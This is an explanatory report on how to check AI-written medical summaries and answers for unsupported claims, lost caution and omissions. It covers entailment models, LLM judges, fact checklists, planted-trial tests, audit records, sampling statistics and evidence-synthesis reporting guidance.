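Searching the page for a number is not enough. The check has to compare what each number measures, its unit, the group of people and the time point. "Drug X prevents 30% of falls" would pass a simple search because the number appears in the abstract, but there it is the share of residents who fell. A search would also fail to find the figure 26, which is not in the abstract, so the software has to calculate it from the risk ratio (1 − 0.74 = 0.26).

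Units can be especially difficult in medicine. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, give the example of checking a claim that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours against a passage that gives the dose as 5 to 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. The two agree for someone who weighs 40 to 80 kg, but software that compares only the numbers would find a mismatch.

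Simple rules for checking claims can do more harm than good. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a checker that their company sells on 29,320 claims, mostly not medical, that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported. One of its rules compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. In the cases it decided, this rule rejected 107 supported claims and only 29 unsupported ones.

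### Splitting an answer into claims

Before software can judge whether a page supports an answer, it usually has to split the answer into atomic claims. "Drug X reduces falls and costs €40 a month" contains two, and a page may support only one.

Jung and colleagues split a text into separate claims in several steps. Software divides the text into sentences, and a model breaks each sentence into single facts. The model then replaces words such as "it" and "these patients" with what they refer to, and adds any missing comparison or condition. Finally, it removes facts that are irrelevant to the question or repeat others. For example, "It also caused fainting" might become "Drug X caused more fainting than placebo in care-home residents over 75", which a checker can judge without the rest of the answer. Two doctors examined the results for 200 sentences and found that the claims covered everything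 important in 98% of them.

Splitting an answer into separate claims can also create errors. If "Drug X may reduce falls, but only in care homes" becomes "Drug X may reduce falls", the checker will judge a broader claim than the one in the answer.

The software that Xu and colleagues used to extract claims from Google's AI Overviews rarely made such mistakes. People found fault with only 24 of the 1,379 claims it extracted from 100 overviews. Its main weakness was missing facts. It found only 83% of them and missed at least one in 62 of the 100 overviews, and no later step can flag a claim that the software didn't extract.

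### Entailment models

A source *entails* a claim if anyone who accepts the source must also accept the claim. An entailment model is a fairly small language model trained on many labelled pairs of texts to estimate whether one text entails the other. It takes the source as the "premise" and the claim as the "hypothesis", then gives three probabilities: that the premise entails the hypothesis, that it contradicts the hypothesis, and that it does neither ("neutral").

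For the claim that 30% fell on drug X and 36% on placebo, the probabilities might be 0.95 for entailment, 0.01 for contradiction and 0.04 for neutral. For "Drug X reduces falls in care-home residents", they might be 0.60, 0.02 and 0.38. If the software accepts every claim with an entailment probability above 0.5, it will accept both, even though the second omits the source's "may".

Entailment models are practical to run on thousands of texts, but their scores can be poor evidence that a summary is faithful to its source. Williams used one to score every sentence in 1,800 summaries of clinical trials against the trial's registry record. For 51 summaries, the average entailment score correlated weakly (0.30) with one person's overall rating of faithfulness and hardly at all (−0.06) with that person's rating for unsupported claims, the most common problem. With so few summaries and only one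 rater, a moderate correlation is still possible.

Williams suggests that a plausible claim gets a normal score if nothing in the record contradicts it. A good entailment model should label such a claim as neutral, so the weakness may be specific to this model. Its average scores were only 0.16 to 0.25, which suggests that it also failed to recognise the support for many correct sentences. Such models usually learn from pairs of short texts, and a trial record is much longer.

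### Language models as judges

An LLM judge follows written instructions to check whether a source supports a claim. The prompt contains the claim, the source text and a definition of each possible verdict, such as "supported", "contradicted" and "not found". It may also include a few worked examples. The judge returns a verdict and ideally quotes the passage it is based on, so that software can confirm that the passage appears in the source.

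The instructions should separate support from relevance. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* gives the example of an answer that describes a Taylor series, a mathematical formula, as a finite sum and cites a page that defines it as an infinite one. The page is on the right subject but contradicts the claim. The most common reason six judges disagreed about a citation's relevance was that the source was on topic but did not fit the facts in the claim.

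Missing evidence is harder to detect than a contradiction. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tested seven models on claims about court decisions. The models wrongly accepted 4.3% of claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of claims for which it contained no evidence. A model can recognise a contradiction from one conflicting passage, but it has to consider the whole text to establish that evidence is missing. For example, a summary might claim that a drug is well tolerated based on an abstract that does not mention side effects.

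### How accurate are the judges?

The judge that Xu and colleagues used disagreed with human annotators on only two of 100 claims, and it was too lenient both times. The sample contained 20 claims for each of the judge's five verdicts. The annotators agreed with the judge on all 60 claims it had flagged, so both disagreements were among the 40 it had passed. The sample is therefore better evidence that the judge's flags are right than that it finds every error. The judge passed about 87,000 claims in the full study. If 5% of those were unsupported, it missed about 4,400 in addition to the 10,816 it flagged.

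Medical claims seem to be harder to judge, even for doctors. The two doctors who labelled claims for the Cochrane benchmark agreed on only 69% of verdicts about precision and 83% about recall. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.52 and 0.66, where 1 is perfect. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, agreed with each doctor about as often as the doctors agreed with each other, averaging 70% for precision and 85% for recall. It is therefore a reasonable substitute for a second doctor, though a single verdict from the model or a doctor can easily be wrong. The doctors needed about six minutes per claim, or three hours for an answer with 30 claims.

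Two fast commercial checkers each accepted about 89% of the supported claims in the wider set used by Hobbs and Hinson, and caught about 67% of the unsupported ones. A leading general-purpose model was stricter, accepting about 80% of the supported claims and catching about 80% of the unsupported ones. The best system's average of the two rates was 79.5%.

One part of that set consists of long news articles with mostly correct summaries, so it resembles summaries of trial reports. One of the fast checkers caught only 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries. The company's own system caught 33, partly because it checked one sentence at a time. A model is more likely to miss a single wrong detail when it checks the whole summary at once.

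### Is the claim as cautious as its source?

Asking whether a page supports a claim is a poor way to detect certainty inflation, because many judges will accept "reduces" when the source says "may reduce". *FACTWASH* (2026) tested this on notes that AI systems had rewritten for later use, some of which presented hearsay as fact. A judge asked whether each note would mislead a later reader missed 14 of the 20 that a person had flagged. Its explanations stated that the "core fact" had survived. A larger model did better but still missed some.

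A separate check should compare only how certain the summary and its source sound. For the conclusions of Cochrane reviews, software can compare set phrases such as "probably reduces" and "may reduce". Other texts use less uniform wording, so a language model has to compare how certain the original passage and the claim sound. This works better for an average over many claims than for a single claim, as in the experiments by Belem and colleagues.

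### Looking for evidence beyond the cited page

All these checks test whether a claim is faithful to its source. Checking whether the claim is true is much harder, and some systems try to do it by searching for independent evidence. Huang and colleagues tested this approach on answers about mental health and pregnancy in which clinicians had marked the errors. For each claim, the software retrieved ten passages from a collection of 30.3 million, and a model labelled the claim as supported, refuted, without evidence or ambiguous.

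With the best search method, GPT-5.4 refuted only 25.6% of the errors that the clinicians found. Counting claims without evidence and ambiguous claims as errors raised this to 55.8%, but more than half of the flags were then wrong according to the clinicians. Longer reasoning did not help, and searching Google instead of the collection lowered the share of refuted errors to 17.4%.

The researchers separated faults in the retrieved passages from mistakes made by the model. A passage could be about the wrong subject or the wrong patients, untrustworthy, unclear about whether it supported the claim, or badly cut from its source. Only 14.5% of the passages from the best search method had none of these faults. The model could make mistakes in selecting or interpreting passages, drawing conclusions, judging its confidence or choosing a verdict, and it could use information that was not in the evidence.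 GPT-5.4 made none of these mistakes in 89% of the cases examined, so the lack of suitable evidence was apparently the bigger problem.

A model can also catch many errors through bad reasoning. Mistral Small 3, the smallest model tested, caught the most errors (34.9%), but its reasoning was sound in only 64% of cases.

### Human labels can be too lenient

Researchers measure a checker's accuracy by comparing it with human judgements, which can be wrong. A summary is usually defined as faithful only if every sentence is faithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found that people often label a summary by its average sentence instead. If nine sentences are faithful and one isn't, they may well call the whole summary faithful.

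To show this, the researchers had five language models judge each sentence in four collections of summaries. In two collections, the human labels were closer to the average of the sentence verdicts than to the strict rule, whichever model gave the verdicts. Results in the other two were mixed. The researchers then reviewed a sample of sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labelled faithful. The share containing real errors ranged from 50% (5 of 10) to 89% (24 of 27) across the collections, although the samples were small.

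*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reports a similar result for answers based on supplied documents. People reviewed 25 apparent false alarms from a judge. None was clearly a false alarm, and in 22 the judge had found a different, genuine error. Some published false-alarm rates are therefore probably too high. Having people label individual claims, as the two doctors did for the Cochrane benchmark, would correct this.

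### How many flags are right?

Most claims in a typical answer are supported, so even a good checker raises many false alarms. Suppose it examines 1,000 claims and 110 of them are unsupported, the share that Xu and colleagues found in AI Overviews. If it catches 90% of these, it flags 99 and misses 11. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 890 supported claims, it raises about 45 false alarms. Of the roughly 144 claims it flags, 69% are actually unsupported.

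The checkers described above are less accurate than that. The table applies their measured rates to the same 1,000 claims. It also applies the rates measured for GPT-5.4 on one set of court citations in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026).

| Checker | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged | Flags | Flags that are right | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 90% | 5% | 144 | 69% | 11 |
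| Fast checker tested by Hobbs and Hinson | 67% | 11% | 172 | 43% | 36 |
| Leading general model in the same test | 80% | 20% | 266 | 33% | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 on court citations | 60% | 13% | 182 | 36% | 44 |

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common errors are, so as summaries improve, reviewers spend a larger share of their time on false alarms. If only 20 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the checker in the example would flag 67 claims, and only 27% of those flags would be correct.

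A flagged claim may therefore be correct, and a reviewer needs to read the source to find out. In the example, reviewing the 144 flagged claims at six minutes each takes about 14 hours, compared with 100 hours for all 1,000 claims. The share of errors is 11% among all claims and 1.3% among those the checker does not flag.

Reviewers with less time can start with the claims that could do the most harm. Kartáč and colleagues have a model rate from 1 to 5 how much harm each claim could do if it were wrong and a vet acted on it. They raise this rating to the power of 2.426, so a claim rated 5 counts about 50 times as much as one rated 1. Suppose an answer about drug X contains four supported claims rated 1 and an unsupported claim, rated 5, that the drug never causes fainting. Although 80% of the claims are supported, the weighted score is 7%.

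## Can a check find what a summary left out?

All the checks described so far start from a sentence in the summary or the answer. Suppose the page summary of the drug X trial reads "In a trial in care homes, 30% of residents over 75 fell on drug X and 36% on placebo." The abstract supports every word and number, so the summary passes, but it leaves out the fainting and the confidence interval. A checker can find these omissions only if it starts from the page, picks out the important facts and looks for each one in the summary.

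Omissions may well be more common than false statements, at least in summaries of patient records. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten doctors' comments on 147 summaries by a 2023 version of GPT-4. The doctors mentioned missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information five times. One summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, although the model had received a note that mentioned it. The tool could process only a small amount of text at once, which probably made the problem worse.

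### Why a gap is hard to see

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2 out of 100, and GPT-4o scored 42.0. Additions were much easier to find. On the poems, three models scored about 99 at finding inserted foreign lines, but 73.5, 32.8 and 30.2 at finding deleted ones.

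Language models probably miss omissions because they work by giving weight to parts of the text in front of them, and a deleted line leaves nothing to weight. When Fu and colleagues put a visible marker in every gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3. Markers don't help in practice, because whoever inserts them must already know where the gaps are.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. A simple program that compares two texts line by line would get a perfect score, but it wouldn't work for a page summary, because a summary rewords the page and should leave most of it out.

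### Five hundred pairs of clinical notes

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges can find omissions in medical texts. The researchers work at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, and they designed one of the methods that did well, so they have an interest in the result. They used transcripts of simulated or scripted consultations and the clinical notes based on them, not web pages and their summaries.

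The researchers first needed notes that were known to be complete. Notes written by clinicians were unsuitable because all 98 that the researchers audited differed from the transcript in some important way. A language model therefore listed the facts in each transcript, other models checked the list, and the researchers used it to repair the note. They then copied the repaired notes and planted one error in each copy. The copy lacked a fact in 298 of the 500 pairs and contained an added or altered statement in the other 202. Clinical notes repeat information, which made facts hard to delete. Of the attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 44% failed a later check, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

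Eight simple judges, all running on the same GPT model without extended reasoning, then rated the notes. Each judge checked either accuracy alone or both accuracy and completeness, and gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. The software asked each judge once or eight times.

The first measure is how often a judge rated a flawed note below the same note without the flaw, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 50%. The judges scored 79% to 94% on additions and alterations, but only 50% to 63% on omissions. The best judge rated the note with the omission lower in 43% of pairs, equal in 41%, and higher in 16%.

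Other researchers found a similar result on a different task. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), the best judge on one set of medical chatbot answers ranked a complete answer above an incomplete one only 56% of the time, where guessing would again score 50%.

In practice, a judge receives one note, without a clean version to compare it with, and has to decide whether to flag it. The second measure therefore compares the share of flawed notes the judge flags with the share of clean notes it flags.

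| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Clean notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best simple judge in the paired test | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Yes-or-no judge, told to check completeness, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Composo's own judge, with an added instruction to report omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% |
| List of facts, each checked separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists the facts first, with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

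Fox and colleagues regard a judge as usable if it flags no more than 10% of clean notes and clearly more of the flawed ones. Neither rewording the prompt nor asking eight times made a simple judge usable. They also tried an optimiser, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best. On consultations the optimiser had not used, its best prompt for a simple judge improved the paired result by 0.4 percentage points, far less than the normal variation between runs.

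### Listing the facts first

The fourth method in the table replaces the open question "Is anything missing?" with a separate check for each important fact. One model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, producing about 39 per consultation. A second step removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance. A judge then looks for each remaining fact in the note, and the software flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

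The list of facts accounts for only about a third of the improvement. On a smaller set of pairs, a simple judge scored 57.0% for omissions. Adding the list to its prompt, while still asking for a single overall score, raised this to 63.4%. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 78.6%.

How the software combines the verdicts also matters. Averaging them hides a missing fact, because one omission out of 38 lowers the average by less than three percentage points. At the same rate of false alarms, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the flawed notes, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

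The optimiser wrote the prompt for the last method in the table, which tells the model to list the facts before checking them. The prompt helped little until the researchers gave the model room to reason. The method then caught more omissions than the longer procedure at about a tenth of the cost (4.6 cents a note instead of 45). However, it gives only a score, while the longer procedure names the missing fact, so a doctor can look it up at once.

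Both methods almost always failed when a fact was missing from its proper place but still appeared elsewhere in the note. The longer procedure caught none of these 57 cases and the single prompt caught four. Without these cases, the detection rates rise to 31% and 44%. Page summaries are short and probably repeat facts less often than the notes do.

The longer procedure was also worse than the simple judges at finding additions, because an invented sentence doesn't remove any facts. A system that uses this procedure still needs the checks for unsupported claims.

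The results are less reliable than the exact percentages make them look, because the researchers chose the rules for flagging a note after seeing some of the results, and no outside doctor has confirmed that the planted omissions matter. On 261 real notes from commercial products, the two methods caught 52% and 85% of the notes with a known omission but also flagged 22% and 44% of the supposedly clean ones. Some of those flags were probably justified, because real notes are rarely complete. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt caught 32% of the notes with a known omission and flagged 5% of the supposedly clean ones.

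Even at the better rates, a pass is weak evidence that nothing is missing. Suppose 300 of 1,000 summaries leave out something important. The longer procedure would flag 74 of these and 19 of the complete ones. Of the 907 summaries that pass, 226 would still have an important omission, so a pass lowers the risk from 30% to 25%. A pass from the single prompt would lower it to 22%.

### Which facts belong on the list?

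A list of facts helps only if it includes the important ones, and models' ratings of importance differ. When two leading models graded the importance of the same details in the consultations, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.18. With written criteria, agreement was 0.66, though that comparison used different models and details.

A check can use doctors' past decisions, instead of a language model's opinion, to judge which information is important. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on records of hospital stays to predict which sentences doctors would cover in their own summaries. For a new patient, a language model checks whether the summary covers the 100 sentences with the highest predicted likelihood. Two doctors reviewed the ten strongest candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries. On average, at least one doctor confirmed 5.6 omissions per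 summary, compared with 3.3 when a language model had judged importance. A version for medical research would need thousands of articles paired with summaries by experts.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, tried to avoid using the judge. Their software changes one fact in the source and measures how much this changes the probability a language model assigns to the same summary. If someone changed the number of residents who fainted on drug X from 36 to 50, a summary with the original number should become less probable, while a summary that never mentions fainting should hardly be affected. On 80 pairs of meeting summaries, the method distinguished complete from incomplete ones 76% to 83% of the time, or 59% to 62% after a correction for the effect of rewording. Someone also has to choose which fact to change, so the method still requires a list.

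### A fixed list for research pages

Trial reports are easier than consultations in one respect, because readers need the same kinds of information from each of them. The list can therefore have fixed headings. A person or a model fills it in from the saved page, with a quotation for each entry, and only then reads the summary. In the opposite order, the summary could influence which facts seem worth listing. For the summary at the start of this section, the result would be:

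| Item | On the saved page | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 800 care-home residents over 75 | Present, without the number |
| Comparison | Placebo | Present |
| Main outcome | Falls within a year | Present, without the period |
| Absolute effect | 30% fell instead of 36% | Present |
| Uncertainty | Risk ratio from 0.68 to 1.02 | Missing |
| Harms | 9% fainted instead of 5% | Missing |
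| Funding | Not stated | Nothing to compare |

The check needs a separate line for each harm. Otherwise, if a page reports both fainting and bleeding, a summary that mentions only the bleeding would pass. As with the clinical notes, one missing harm should be enough to flag the summary, whatever its total score.

"Not stated" is a useful entry because it shows that the page itself is incomplete. The reader then has to look in the full article or a trial register, which will often be necessary with abstracts. *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline* (Abiola, Nepogodiev and colleagues, 2026) scored 651 abstracts of surgical trials on 14 items from CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting trials. The abstracts earned 37% of the possible points for harms and 1% for funding.

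The same study suggests that a list also helps when a model writes the summary. When GPT-4o rewrote the abstracts from the full articles, with instructions based on the list, the score for harms rose to between 80% and 84%. GPT-4o also did the scoring, which weakens this result. Its scores agreed fairly well with two experts' scores (0.71, where 1 is perfect), but that comparison covered only 20 abstracts.

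### Tests on medical literature

*FactPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested parts of such a list on trial abstracts. Two senior medical students rated how well 345 plain-language summaries by three older models conveyed the population, treatment, comparison, outcome and results. GPT-4 then rated the same summaries. Its average ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the students' when it rated the summaries directly, and 0.63 when it first extracted these items from the abstract and the summary, so making a list hardly helped. The list had no items for harms, uncertainty or funding.

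*TracSum* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) did include side effects. Models summarised seven aspects of melanoma trials from their abstracts, one at a time, and the researchers measured how many facts from a human-checked reference each summary contained. GPT-4o recovered 74% of them. The most complete version of the researchers' own system recovered 80% overall, but 76% for side effects and only 61% for outcomes. The true figures may be higher, because the automatic scoring sometimes overlooked a match. But if a model fills in the checklist, some lines will probably be incomplete, and the check cannot detect that the summary left out a fact if the checklist left it out too.

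Checking only the headings is not enough either. *InfoLossQA* (2024) analysed what simplified versions of trial abstracts had lost. About 53% of the losses in a sample concerned details of the method, such as the population or the study protocol, and 18% concerned results. The simplified versions rarely lost everything under a heading. A check therefore has to compare the entries under each heading, because one that tests only whether the summary mentions a population would accept "older adults" for the residents in the drug X trial.

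Summaries written by people also leave things out. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists' literature summaries scored 8.86 out of 10 for completeness and a Claude Sonnet model's scored 8.40, a difference that could be due to chance.

None of these studies measured how many planted omissions a list would catch in summaries of research articles. The closest evidence is the detection rates from the clinical notes, which may not apply to research articles.

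### Evidence lost before the summary

Even a perfect list cannot reveal a study that the summarising model never received, such as a trial report ranked below the cut-off. To find these missing studies, a tester has to know in advance what the system should have found.

A tester can check for omissions by adding the search result for a decisive trial to those that the ranking model receives, then following it through each step to the answer. *Tessera* traced evidence in a similar way for questions about Wikipedia. An invented trial works better than a famous one, whose result the model may report from memory without having read the page, but the tester must keep the invented trial in a closed collection where no patient can find it. Its title and snippet should be as dull as those of real trial reports, since a title that repeats the question would make the test too easy.

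One planted trial appearing in an answer shows little. Even if 20 planted trials on 20 different questions all appear in the answers, the system could still be leaving out up to about 14% of such trials.

Shuffling the search results before the ranking step exposes position bias. The tester might rank the same 30 results in 20 random orders and count how often the trial report finishes in the top five. The original order also needs 20 runs, because a model can rank identical input differently each time. If the report finishes in the top five 18 times in the original order and 10 times in the shuffled orders, its ranking depends heavily on where the search engine listed it.

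The tester can also vary the cut-off and leave everything else unchanged. If the answer recommends drug X without reservation when the system keeps five results, but mentions fainting when it keeps ten, a page ranked sixth to tenth probably supplied the warning. If the trial is missing even with a cut-off of 30, the ranking is not the cause, and the tester should look at the queries and the search engine. A higher cut-off helps diagnose the problem but does not always fix it, because the extra pages can include weak sources that make the answer worse.

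For a question that a recent systematic review has covered, the studies in the review can serve as the answer key. In this invented example, the review included 12 studies:

| Stage | Studies remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Included in the review | 12 | |
| Found by the search | 9 | 3 |
| Above the cut-off | 5 | 4 |
| Fetched with usable text | 4 | 1 |
| Used in the answer | 3 | 1 |

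The system used a quarter of the studies, and the cut-off caused the largest loss. To make the test fair, the tester has to block the system's access to the review itself, as Jung and colleagues did. The tester should count studies rather than articles, since one trial can produce several articles. The answer key should exclude studies published after the reviewers' last search, and finding one shouldn't count as a mistake.

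A plain count treats all studies as equally important. In the example of drug Y, missing the small trial would lose 3% of the weight in the pooled result, while missing the large one would lose 97%, so it makes sense to report the share of the weight as well as the number of studies. But the weights apply to only one outcome, and a small study with little influence on the main result may be the only one that reported a serious harm.

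Reviewers can also overlook a study, or exclude one for a reason that doesn't matter to the person asking. If the system uses a study that is not in the review, someone should read the study before counting its use as an error.

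## What should people record and check before relying on such a summary?

An ordinary answer does not come with the records needed to trace a lost study or a distorted finding. Menczer and his co-authors describe a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride out of his diet and then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide. He was hospitalised with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors learned about ChatGPT only after days of treatment, when he was well enough to explain. They could not retrieve the conversation, so nobody could establish whether the chatbot had recommended bromide as food, left out a warning, or given an answer that the man misunderstood.

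### Records to keep

A system that answers medical questions should keep a record of every step, because asking the same question again may not reproduce the original summary. The search engine may return other pages, the pages may have changed, and the company may have replaced the model. Even the same model can summarise the same page differently the second time.

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
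|---|---|
| The question and every search query, with the date and time | Whether the search could have found the trial |
| The full ranked list, discarded results included, in the search engine's order and in the model's | Whether the ranking step or the cut-off removed the trial |
| The text of each page as fetched, with the server's status code | Whether the finding reached the system |
| Every page summary and every set of notes | Which rewording changed or dropped the finding |
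| The version, settings and full prompt of each model | Whether an instruction or a new version caused the error |
| The final answer with its links | What the reader saw |

Suppose a patient taking drug X faints, and her doctor finds that an answer called the drug "well tolerated". The records show that the trial report ranked third and that the saved page includes a sentence about fainting. The page summary omits that sentence, and the prompt for the summary asked only for the main result, so the developer knows which prompt to change. With only the answer and its links, the doctor could see that the report mentions fainting, but not whether the software had received the whole page or at which step the sentence was lost.

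Developers should keep the discarded results. Without them, a reader can't tell whether the search engine missed a trial or the model ranked it too low to include.

These records take little space. Five queries with 30 results each produce 150 titles and snippets, or about 90,000 characters if each title and its snippet total 600. Twenty-five pages of 50,000 characters each add 1.25 million. With the summaries and prompts, the record of one answer takes up roughly 1.5 megabytes, less than many phone photos. Privacy is a harder problem than storage, since a question can reveal an illness. Menczer and his co-authors want rules on who may see such data and under what protections.

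People who use a public service can save much less: the exact question, the date, the whole answer (including any part behind a "Show more" button), the model's name if it is shown, and copies of the linked pages. These records are enough to check whether the answer matches its sources, but not to find out what the ranking step discarded.

### Checking a random sample

A service that gives thousands of answers a day cannot have people check every claim, but it can have them check a random sample. By the rule of three, if all *n* claims in the sample are correct, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 claims.

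To see why, suppose that exactly 1% of all claims are wrong. Each randomly chosen claim is then correct with a probability of 0.99, and the chance that all 300 are correct is

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

If 1% or more of the summary's claims were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors less than 5% of the time, so finding none gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. If the checkers find one error among the 300 claims, this upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and with five errors it rises to 3.5%.

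Doctors in the Cochrane benchmark needed six minutes per claim, so checking 300 claims would take 30 hours. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% would require checking 3,000 claims without finding an error, which would take 300 hours.

The rule assumes that errors are independent, but errors within one answer often are not, because a single misread page can make several claims wrong. In the extreme case, where all the claims in an answer are right or wrong together, 300 claims from ten answers count as only ten observations, and the limit is 26% instead of 1%. Drawing one claim from each of 300 answers is safer. The result applies only to the system that produced the sample, so a new model or prompt requires a new sample.

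### Claims to check in full

An overall error rate of 1% can still be too high for a patient, because the rate may be much higher among the claims that matter most. Suppose one claim in 20 would change a treatment if it were wrong, such as a dose or a warning about who should not take a drug. A random sample of 300 claims would contain about 15 of these. Even if all 15 are correct, the error rate among such claims could be as high as 18%. Those errors would make up only 0.9% of all claims, which is below the overall limit of 1%.

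Someone should check every claim that could change a treatment, and a sample of the rest. In an answer about drug X, the claims that could change a treatment would include its effect on falls, the people it was tested on, the dose and the risk of fainting. Checking five such claims at six minutes each takes about half an hour. The checker should compare each claim with the saved page, not a summary of it, and read the page for harms that the answer leaves out.

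### How many errors do people catch?

The calculation for the random sample assumed that the checkers notice every error. If they catch only 70% of errors, the upper limit on the error rate for 300 claims with no detected errors rises from 1% to 1.4%.

An organisation can measure how well its checkers detect errors by adding known errors to the claims they review. A checker who finds 14 of 20 planted errors has a detection rate of 70%, though with so few errors the true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. At a detection rate of 46%, the limit would be 2.2%. The planted errors should include subtle ones, such as "reduces" in place of "may reduce", because a checker who spots every invented number may still miss changes like this. The organisation can also use the exercise to measure how long a careful check takes.

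Evidence from related tasks suggests that one person is not enough to check such a summary. The two doctors in the Cochrane benchmark often disagreed, and one person screening abstracts can miss about 13% of the relevant studies. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025) therefore suggest in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* that a model could act as a second reviewer in rapid reviews, where often only one person screens abstracts.

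Suppose a person and a model each miss 15% of relevant studies, and the team keeps every study that either selects. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only about 2% of the relevant studies. The real figure would probably be higher, since an abstract that omits the study design can mislead both. The benefit also depends on the person deciding before seeing the model's choices, because someone who only approves the model's list does not check the studies it left out.

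### What evidence organisations ask of authors

Flemyng and colleagues wrote their statement for four organisations that publish systematic reviews: Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Review authors may use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the review's methods or integrity. They remain responsible for the result, and people must oversee the AI.

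Authors must declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement. That includes selecting studies, extracting data, judging the risk of bias, combining results, rating certainty, and writing about the strength of the evidence or summarising it in plain language. They generally need not declare help with spelling or grammar. The report should give:

- the name and version of the tool and the date of use
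- the tasks it performed and any changes to its normal set-up
- evidence that it works well enough for this particular review
- the steps the authors took to verify its output
- the authors' interests in the tool and the sources of its funding
- its limitations and how they could affect the review

Where practical, authors should also publish the prompts, outputs, data and code. They should decide on the use of AI when they write the protocol, and consider how much harm an error could do. For a review of drug X, part of the declaration might read:

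> We used a search assistant (version of 3 March 2026) to rank 150 results by title and snippet. Two of us independently read the 125 results it discarded and found one eligible trial, which we included. We did not test the assistant on titles in other languages.

At half a minute per result, this check would take each author about an hour. It also removes most of the danger of a cut-off, at least for studies that the search engine found.

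### What they ask of toolmakers

The four organisations support the aims of RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis), a set of recommendations from more than 30 authors. Thomas and Hair write in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* that the first version appeared in September 2024. The second, from summer 2025, consists of three papers, which cover recommendations for each role, how to build and evaluate tools, and how to choose them. The team has since updated it twice and submitted it to a journal.

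RAISE recommends that toolmakers develop and test their products openly, explain when a tool works best and where it fails, disclose their interests, and keep monitoring the tool. Flemyng and colleagues add that toolmakers should publish clear terms of use and full reports of their tests, including the subjects and sources of the test data. An author can then judge whether a tool tested on English-language drug trials is likely to work for a different kind of review.

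In *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz suggest that people choosing a tool ask whether the model version and prompts are on record, whether the test data were separate from the training data, and whether performance can change over time. They advise authors to consider not using a tool if nobody has published a test of it in a relevant context, if the only favourable results come from the developer, or if users cannot audit its output. Users would have trouble auditing an AI Overview on a public search page because they do not see the discarded results or the page summaries.

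Thomas and Hair distinguish validation from verification. Validation means testing beforehand whether a tool performs a task well enough. They require it for selecting studies, extracting data and judging quality. Verification means a person checks the actual output, such as drafted text. A web answer needs both, because the system selects studies when it ranks results, extracts data when it summarises a page and drafts text when it writes the answer.

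One of their slides contains only the sentence "Summarisation is not synthesis". For drug Y, an accurate summary would report four favourable pages and one unfavourable one, but a synthesis would count the four favourable pages as one small trial.

The guidance does not set a minimum level of performance for a tool, and Thomas and Hair acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on one. An author can follow every reporting rule and still use a tool that misses 10% of the relevant studies, if they can justify that rate for the review. The rules also apply to people who publish reviews with these organisations, not to search companies answering patients' questions.

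### What published tests leave out

Many published tests of medical systems would not give an author the evidence these rules require. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 157 studies, published between January 2024 and mid-May 2026, of health care systems that retrieve documents before a model writes an answer.

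| What the studies reported | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by people | 94 of 157 | 60% |
| How well those people agreed | 26 of 94 | 28% |
| A separate test of the retrieved evidence | 47 of 157 | 30% |
| A formal test of safety | 45 of 157 | 29% |
| Whether the retrieved evidence supported the answer | 41 of 157 | 26% |
| The same for single claims, sentences or citations | 22 of 157 | 14% |
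| Whether cited sources were real, accurate and supported the text | 12 of 157 | 8% |
| How the system handled conflicting evidence | 9 of 157 | 6% |
| Use or monitoring in real care | 3 of 157 | 2% |

In 110 of the studies, the researchers did not report a separate test of retrieval. If one of these systems gives a wrong answer about a drug, readers cannot tell from the published results whether it usually fails to find the relevant trial or usually misreports it. Improvements are just as hard to explain, because developers may attribute them to better search when they came from a better prompt.

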